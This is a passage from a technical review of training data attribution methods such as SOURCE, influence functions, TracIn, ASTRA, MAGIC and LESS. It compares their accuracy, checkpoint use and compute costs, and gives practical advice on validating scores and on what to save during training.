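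### Results for fully trained models

Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments and grouped them into early, middle and late segments. They measured the LDS on random halves of the training data. The table shows the results for a small network that trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST.

| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, average over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
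| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SOURCE did as well with one run as influence functions did with ten. HYDRA scored low even though it uses the example's gradient at every step of the run. It sets the Hessian to zero, so it treats earlier effects as never fading. Its low score suggests that a rough account of curvature at six checkpoints is more useful than a complete record of the gradients.

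With a single run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task, including regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. With ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with the image classifier ResNet-9. Three segments usually did better than one, although one could also work well. When the test removed a single example instead of half the data, the correlations dropped sharply for all methods, probably because retraining noise hid such small effects.

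Bae, Lin and colleagues also tested each method's highest-ranked training examples. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the training examples scored as most helpful and retrained the network. Removing those ranked highest by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing the same number ranked highest by other methods, including on CIFAR-10. This test matters to someone who wants to know which examples a prediction depends on, because the LDS mostly measures the combined effect of thousands of examples.

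### Results for unfinished models

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the preprint of the same work, also reports a test on small networks that were far from convergence. The networks trained for only three epochs, with a checkpoint saved after each, on FashionMNIST and Concrete (a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete) with 30% of the targets altered. TracIn beat influence functions on both datasets, although influence functions had done better on the fully trained models. SOURCE beat both methods, and its scores from a single run were typically better than the other methods' averages over ten runs.

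The comparison exaggerates the weakness of influence functions, however, because Bae, Lin and colleagues gave them damping of only $10^{-8}$. The FashionMNIST run lasted about 280 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. By SOURCE's formula, a run of that length implies damping of about 0.036, more than three million times as much. The influence functions therefore predicted the result of a far longer run. Testing influence functions with damping of 0.036 would have shown how much of SOURCE's advantage comes from the right damping and how much from using several checkpoints.

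Linear models give a cleaner test of non-convergence, because different runs can't settle in separate local minima. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a linear regression on Concrete and a logistic regression on diabetes data, both for three epochs. SOURCE with one segment had a higher LDS than influence functions and TracIn at every subset size. On Concrete, they repeated the retraining test with different lengths of training. The gap between SOURCE and influence functions was largest after a few epochs and shrank with longer training. At the exact optimum, influence functions predicted retraining almost perfectly, so stopping early was enough to make them less accurate, even in a convex model.

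### Training in two stages

Many models are trained on one dataset and then on another. An influence function can't separate the two stages, so users have to pool the data and assume that the final model is optimal for all of it. This is a poor assumption if the second stage has made the model forget part of what it learned in the first.

SOURCE can treat each stage as a segment. The effect of a first-stage example on the final parameters is then $-S_2r_1$, which is the change the example made during the first stage multiplied by how much of that change survives the second. The change fades in directions where the second dataset's loss curves steeply, but can remain where that loss is flat.

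Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a network for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They also trained a larger network on cartoons, photos and sketches, then on art paintings. The task was to predict how removing data from the first dataset would affect the network on queries from the second. SOURCE again had the highest LDS. Methods that ignore the boundary between stages are at an obvious disadvantage here, so the result mainly shows that the segments carry useful information about when training used the data.

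### Better solvers and the same kind of damping

Part of the error in all these scores comes from EK-FAC rather than from the checkpoints. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tackles this error with a method called ASTRA. The usual alternative to EK-FAC is to solve for the inverse gradually. Starting from some vector $v_0$, the solver repeats

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\big((G+\lambda I)v_k-\nabla L(q)\big)$$

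until $v$ settles at $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is gradient descent on a quadratic function, so flat directions converge last, and the solver can need thousands of steps.

Stopping this solver early has the same effect as stopping training early. After $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, the result is close to the converged solution with extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of 0.1, the extra damping is still about 0.01 after 1,000 steps. A researcher who sets damping to $10^{-4}$ and stops after 1,000 steps has effectively used about 100 times that much, so the score corresponds to a shorter training run than intended.

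ASTRA speeds up the solver by multiplying each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse. If the solver starts at zero with a step size of 1, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct that answer's errors. In most tests it converged in fewer than 200 steps.

Much of what looked like a failure of the theory came from a poor approximation of the inverse. With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several runs often raised this to 0.6. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which this network uses. That may also explain why CIFAR-10 was the one exception to SOURCE's lead. These tests gave influence functions the damping implied by SOURCE, so they are a fairer measure of how well influence functions can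 work with the final checkpoint.

ASTRA also improves SOURCE in almost all settings. It replaces $F_r$ with the damped inverse, which the solver can compute, but still approximates $F_S$ with EK-FAC because the researchers found no evidence that a more accurate $F_S$ helped. This suggests that the exact rate at which old effects fade matters less than what each segment adds, at least in runs this short.

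In another experiment, restricting the scores to directions of high curvature lowered the LDS, so the flat directions contain much of the useful information. Those directions are also where the effect depends most on how long training lasted and where a wrong damping value does the most harm.

### A separate score for every training step

SOURCE gives an example one average effect per segment. It cannot tell whether training used the example at the start of the segment or at the end. Data value embedding, from Wang and colleagues, keeps that information. It works backwards from the last step and gives each example a vector $e_t(z)$ for each step $t$ that used it:

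$$e_t(z)=\eta_t(I-M_t)\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

$$M_{t-1}=M_t+\sum_{z\in B_t}e_t(z)\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^{\top}$$

$B_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$, the learning rate includes the division by minibatch size, and $M$ is zero at the last step. Substituting the first line into the second shows that $I-M_t$ is the product of the matrices $I-\eta_kG_k$ over all later steps. Each $G_k$ is the sum of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$ over the minibatch. The vector therefore has the same form as Hara and colleagues' estimate, with products of gradients in place of the Hessian. Its dot product with the query's gradient at the final parameters predicts how much removing the example from that step would change the query's loss. One backward pass produces vectors that can be used for all queries, whereas MAGIC needs a new pass for each query.

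The replacement for the Hessian can be inaccurate once a model fits its labels. In the logistic example, the squared slope is two thirds of the true curvature at $p=0.6$ but only 1/99 of it at $p=0.99$. Underestimating the curvature would make the method overestimate how long earlier effects last. The two quantities agree on average if the labels are as unpredictable as the model's probabilities imply, so the problem should be smaller in language-model pretraining than for a classifier that has memorised its data.

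SOURCE's equal segments don't fit well with the brief opening period of large effects that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia-410M. With three segments, that period would fill less than an eighth of the first, and SOURCE would average it with the long period of small effects that followed. If only two checkpoints fall in that segment, both could easily miss the opening period. Bae, Lin and colleagues suggest placing segment boundaries where gradients or Hessians change, but they left this to future work.

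### Costs and tests on language models

SOURCE needs curvature estimates and training gradients at every checkpoint it uses, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times as much with three segments. On FashionMNIST, averaging lowered the LDS only from 0.46 to 0.42. On other tasks, the averaged version also beat influence functions but was generally less accurate than full SOURCE.

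| Method | Records needed from training | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final checkpoint | One set of curvature estimates and training gradients |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | Six checkpoints | About three times as much |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | About six times as much |
| SOURCE with ASTRA | Six checkpoints | Hundreds of extra solver steps per query and segment |
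| Data value embedding | Gradient of each example at every step that used it | One backward pass for all queries |
| MAGIC | A few saved states and the exact training recipe | Three to five times the training compute per query |

SOURCE also needs the learning rates, the number of steps and the optimizer's settings. Many developers publish only a model's final checkpoint. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, notes that for such models SOURCE and MAGIC are limited to fine-tuning, where users can save their own checkpoints. It generally recommends the method closest to full unrolled differentiation that the user has the resources to run.

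The tests on language models have also used fine-tuning. Bae, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the roughly 120-million-parameter GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods. *Bergson* reports scores for SOURCE of $0.387\pm0.039$ and $0.431\pm0.048$ on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, based on 400 retrained models. These scores are high enough to be useful, but well below the 0.97 that MAGIC reached in fine-tuning Gemma-2B. However, MAGIC's test fixed the random seed and removed much less data.

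Fine-tuning is a favourable case for SOURCE, because a pretrained model usually changes less than one that starts from random parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues also chose tasks that take less than 20 minutes to train, because even then the retraining for a single LDS test could take 210 hours. These experiments support using six checkpoints in place of a short run, but they do not test a pretraining run of tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, where it is much harder to justify assuming that gradients and curvature are constant.

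## Which checkpoints should one use?

The right choice depends on what the score is for. The final checkpoint is enough to find out what a finished model is sensitive to, but finding out when a skill appeared takes several checkpoints from the middle of the run. The table lists a suggested starting point for each purpose. It measures compute in units of one influence function at one checkpoint, including its curvature estimate and the gradients of all the training examples.

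| Purpose | Checkpoints | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a finished model | The final one | Influence function | 1 |
| Predict the next few steps | The current one, with its optimizer state | Gradient dot product that uses the optimizer's actual update | Below 1, since it needs no curvature estimate |
| Credit data for a whole run | About six, spread over the run | SOURCE | About 6, or 3 with averaged parameters |
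| Credit data for one exact run, as accurately as possible | Every step, recomputed from saved states | MAGIC | Three to five training runs per query |
| Find when the model learned a skill | Several before, during and after the change in behaviour | A separate score at each checkpoint | 1 per checkpoint |

### Explaining a finished model

To study the final model's behaviour, one should use the final model's gradients. In Wei and colleagues' tests on small networks, influence functions at the final parameters held steady or improved as training continued, as long as the inverse Hessian was accurate. The damping should be roughly 1 divided by the summed learning rate over the relevant training period.

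In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that final-checkpoint scores can be used to find the data behind an unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B for one epoch on datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They then used EK-FAC to score the training data at each fine-tuned model's parameters, with that model's responses as queries. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, another language model rated the new responses as much less "evil". Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset.

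This is good evidence that the ranking is useful. But half of each dataset was faulty, so a method could do well just by recognising faulty examples, without predicting how much each one matters. Kowal and colleagues also didn't compare the final checkpoint with earlier ones. Adding earlier checkpoints helps to find memorised errors, which may have almost no gradient left at the end of training.

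### Predicting the next steps of training

Here the best choice is the current checkpoint. Schioppa and colleagues also tried TracIn with three BERT checkpoints, chosen as TracIn's inventors advise. The predictions were no better than with one checkpoint, and their peak accuracy was slightly lower. This makes sense because older gradients come from a model that has since changed.

They used short-horizon scores to correct wrong predictions. For each misclassified test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer and relabeled them with the test example's correct class. They then trained for at most 50 steps with extra weight on these examples. The baseline did the same with random training examples from the wrongly predicted class. For BERT on film reviews, the influential examples corrected far more errors than the random ones, and in fewer steps. For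 the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the influential examples raised the success rate by only 2% and cut the number of steps by 6%.

A second version kept the original labels and gave extra weight to the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction. It also beat the baseline for BERT but was ineffective for the ResNet, where only 54% of these examples belonged to the correct class. Evidence against one class supports the other when there are only two, but with ten classes it could support any of the remaining nine. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's less accurate influence scores also contributed to its small gains.

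Fifty steps can still be a long horizon, though, if the learning rate is high. The corrections used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, 100 times BERT's original rate, so 50 correction steps had the same summed learning rate as 5,000 ordinary ones. Changing a label also differs from changing an example's weight. The experiment shows that the scores can find useful examples to train on, but it is weaker evidence of how accurately they predict short-term effects.

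Deng and colleagues used short-horizon scores to select data during training. At each step they drew a batch of candidates, predicted how training on each one would change the validation loss $K$ steps later, and kept the best. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they kept 32 of every 64 candidates and tried values of $K$ from 2 to 25.

| Learning rate | Best $K$ | Learning rate summed over $K$ steps |
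|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 | 0.05 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 | 0.0025 |

Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more prediction error. The last column shows that cutting the learning rate tenfold does not by itself justify looking ten times as far ahead, so it is safer to tune $K$ again.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instruction data, keeping half the candidates, and measured perplexity on a question-answering test (lower perplexity means better predictions). Selecting data during training, looking just two steps ahead, gave 1.886. Scoring the data over a complete run and then training again on the best examples gave 1.957, and TracIn gave 2.152. When they kept 80% of the candidates, the first two methods were practically tied, at 1.933 and 1.939. Looking two steps ahead therefore did at least as well as scoring over a complete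 run, without needing that run first.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to use the current checkpoint, because the model generates its own training data as it trains. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score a language model's attempts at a problem just before training on them. Each score is the dot product of the attempt's gradient and the gradient on a set of human-preferred solutions. They discard attempts with negative scores and give more weight to those with higher scores. On grade-school maths problems, exact-match accuracy for five models was about 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some of this gain may come from the extra information that the human-preferred solutions provide about what a good answer looks like.

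### Crediting data for a whole run

*Bergson* compares SOURCE with three other methods in the GPT-2 test from the previous section.

| Method | Part of the run it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, an influence function with compressed gradients | Final checkpoint | 0.184 |

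SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC is well outside the margin of error, so the extra checkpoints seem worthwhile here. MAGIC's lead is much larger, but the set-up follows Ilyas and Engstrom's, which suits a method that scores one particular run. *Bergson* also promises correlations above 0.9 only in "well-behaved settings", and the failures on long arithmetic runs show why that condition matters.

*Bergson* suggests using MAGIC when accuracy is crucial, for example to filter out hazardous knowledge. In one experiment, *Bergson* fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 steps at the stated batch size. Most of the tokens come from a dataset for studying how to remove dangerous knowledge. It then scores every token with MAGIC, removes the most influential 10% and trains again. The loss on a biosecurity test rises by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random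 tokens. MAGIC clearly identified tokens that matter, but without a less compute-intensive method for comparison, we can't tell whether MAGIC was necessary.

A TracIn sum is suitable for describing how the loss fell during a run but is a poor estimate of the effect of removing data. When noise between seeds is the main problem, extra training runs usually help more than extra checkpoints from one run.

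### Finding when a model learned a skill

To track how influence changes during training, one should keep the scores from different checkpoints separate, because a sum can hide a change of sign. The checkpoints also need to be close enough together to show the change. Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart for Lee, Smith and colleagues to see it. To save computation, one can first test the skill being studied at widely spaced checkpoints, then compute influence scores only around the point where performance changes.

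Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities*, tried to infer from self-influence the order in which vision-language models, which take both images and text, learn skills. They grouped test tasks by how similarly the model learned them, assigned training examples to each group, and tracked each group's average self-influence over training. If a group's average was high or rose sharply early on, they treated its skill as more basic and put its data earlier in a new training schedule. The small model SmolVLM-256M did slightly better on average with 5% of the original data than with all of it.

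This supports the method as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the inferred order is right. Self-influence measures gradient size, which is also large when a model does badly on an example and isn't improving. Li, Ma and colleagues use total self-influence over training to measure difficulty. Testing the skill directly at the same checkpoints would show whether the model was learning it or still doing badly at it.

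### What language-model researchers do

Researchers often score only the final checkpoint because it is the only one available, as with Llama and Qwen. Software also affects the choice, since only dattri, of the three open-source libraries that *Bergson* compares, supports TracIn with several checkpoints. When there are many queries, *Bergson* recommends storing the training gradients from one checkpoint and reusing them. Doing the same for six checkpoints would take six times the storage.

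Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, do use several checkpoints. Their method selects instruction-tuning data, which teaches a language model to follow instructions, for a particular skill. The difficulty is that the checkpoints depend on the training data, which the scores are supposed to select. Xia and colleagues get around this by first training on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, updating only a small set of added parameters and saving a checkpoint after each epoch. The score of a candidate $z$ for a query $q$ is

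$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the update that the Adam optimizer would make from $z$. Without the cosine, the method would favour short responses, which tend to have larger gradients.

To test the method, they trained Llama-2-7B on the top 5% of the candidates and averaged its scores on three benchmarks.

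| How they selected the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Pretrained model, before any fine-tuning | 46.2 |
| One fine-tuning checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Four fine-tuning checkpoints | 49.3 |

Using one checkpoint gave just over half of the improvement over random selection that using four did. Computing gradients at four checkpoints took 48 GPU-hours, and the time is proportional to the number of checkpoints, so one would take about 12. Xia and colleagues suggest that several checkpoints help because gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. The second row is harder to interpret because the pretrained model came without its optimizer state, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients there instead of Adam's updates.

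Data selection may not require very precise scores. Xia and colleagues found that data selected with Llama-2-7B worked about as well for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B as data selected with those models. If another model's gradients are good enough for selecting data, the exact checkpoint probably matters less than it does for explaining one particular model. Readers also can't infer which checkpoints a study used from the name of its method, since *Bergson* lists LESS among the methods that use only one.

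### Three checks before trusting a score

The first check is whether a leftover gradient affects the query. The length of the gradient is hard to interpret by itself, but the scores contain a more useful measure. Let $s_i$ be the influence score of training example $i$. The training gradients average to the gradient of the full training loss, so the scores average to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i=-\nabla L(q,\tilde\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla R(\tilde\theta)$$

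The right-hand side is the predicted change in the query's loss from a Newton step on all the data. At a converged point it is zero for every query.

In the one-parameter model, with $\theta$ itself as the query, the scores of examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 at $\theta=1$ are 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their average is 2, which is how far $\theta$ still has to move. At $\theta=3$ the scores are $-2$, $-1$, 0 and 3, and their average is zero. The standard deviation is 1.9 in both cases. When the average is as large as the standard deviation, the signs of the scores may be wrong, although their order may still be useful.

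This check takes almost no compute if the scores cover the whole training set or a large random sample. With damping, it measures how much the query would change over the shorter period that the damping implies. If the training objective includes a penalty on the parameters, $\nabla R$ should include the penalty's gradient. The check doesn't work for scores that rescale each gradient, such as those from LESS.

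The best way to measure the gradient's length directly is to average the gradients over two separate random samples of the data and take the dot product of the two averages. This estimates the squared length of the full gradient without the upward bias that minibatch noise causes in logged gradient norms.

The second check is to compute the scores at two nearby checkpoints and compare the rankings, including the overlap among the top examples. Low agreement can mean that the model is changing quickly, but it can also come from noise in the calculation. Repeating the calculation at one checkpoint with a different random projection or a different sample for the curvature estimate shows how much of the disagreement comes from noise. High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because late in a run the learning rate may be so low that the two checkpoints are almost the same model,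 and their scores can share the same error.

Kowal and colleagues ran a similar comparison to see whether they could save computation by using only some of the model's layers. The scores usually correlated above 0.9 with those from all layers, but on two datasets the correlation fell to 0.6–0.7 when they skipped the most layers. An approximation that works on one dataset may therefore need checking again on another.

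The third check, a short continuation, is the only one that tests the predictions against actual training. As in the matched test described earlier, but on a smaller scale, one copy of the checkpoint trains on all the data, one trains without the highest-scoring examples, and the others each train without a random group of the same size. Comparing the copies shows whether the scores do better than chance and for how long. *Bergson*'s trainer leaves examples out by setting their loss to zero, which keeps the order and composition of the minibatches unchanged. With five random groups and 100 steps per copy, the test takes 700 training steps.

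| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The average score is large compared with the standard deviation | Unfinished training | Don't rely on the signs, and measure effects against a copy trained on all the data |
| Repeated calculations at one checkpoint disagree | Numerical noise | Use larger projections or more data for the curvature estimate |
| Calculations are repeatable, but nearby checkpoints disagree | Rapid learning | Report each checkpoint separately, or use a method that covers the run |
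| Predictions fail from the first step | A poor inverse Hessian or the wrong optimizer | Fix the calculation before trying other checkpoints |
| Predictions start well and then fade | A short horizon | State the horizon, or recompute the scores during training |
| Predictions hold for only one random seed | Effects specific to that run | Average over independent runs |

### What to save during training

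Many of these methods and checks are impossible if the developer saves only the parameters. The most important thing to save besides the parameters is the optimizer's state. Saving Adam's two running averages triples a checkpoint's size, from 4 to 12 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each.

If training resumes from a checkpoint without the saved optimizer state, Adam's running averages start at zero. Adam's first update then moves almost every parameter by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, so the test no longer measures ordinary training. Schioppa and colleagues reloaded Adam's state when they made their BERT corrections. LESS also needs the saved state, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes how LESS combines the stored averages with each candidate's gradient.

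The record should also include the type of optimizer and its settings, because Deng and colleagues' AdamW derivative helps only if training used AdamW. For a small network trained with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD derivative had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured effects, and the AdamW derivative only 0.047. A partial correction can also make predictions worse, as happened with TracIn when Schioppa and colleagues rescaled BERT's gradients with part of Adam's state.

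Researchers need the learning rate at every step to weight checkpoint sums and choose the damping, and it takes almost no space to store. They also need an ordered list of the examples in each minibatch and the random seeds. Without the order, they can't build a matched pair of runs or tell which checkpoint came just before training used a given example. It makes sense to save checkpoints more often early in the run and around sudden drops in the loss, when rankings are likely to change fastest.

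MAGIC requires more planning because, according to Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, the library runs the training itself and saves the intermediate states it needs. One version saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps, or roughly 100 for a 10,000-step run. Someone who decides to use MAGIC after an ordinary run must repeat that run exactly, with the original data order, seeds and settings.
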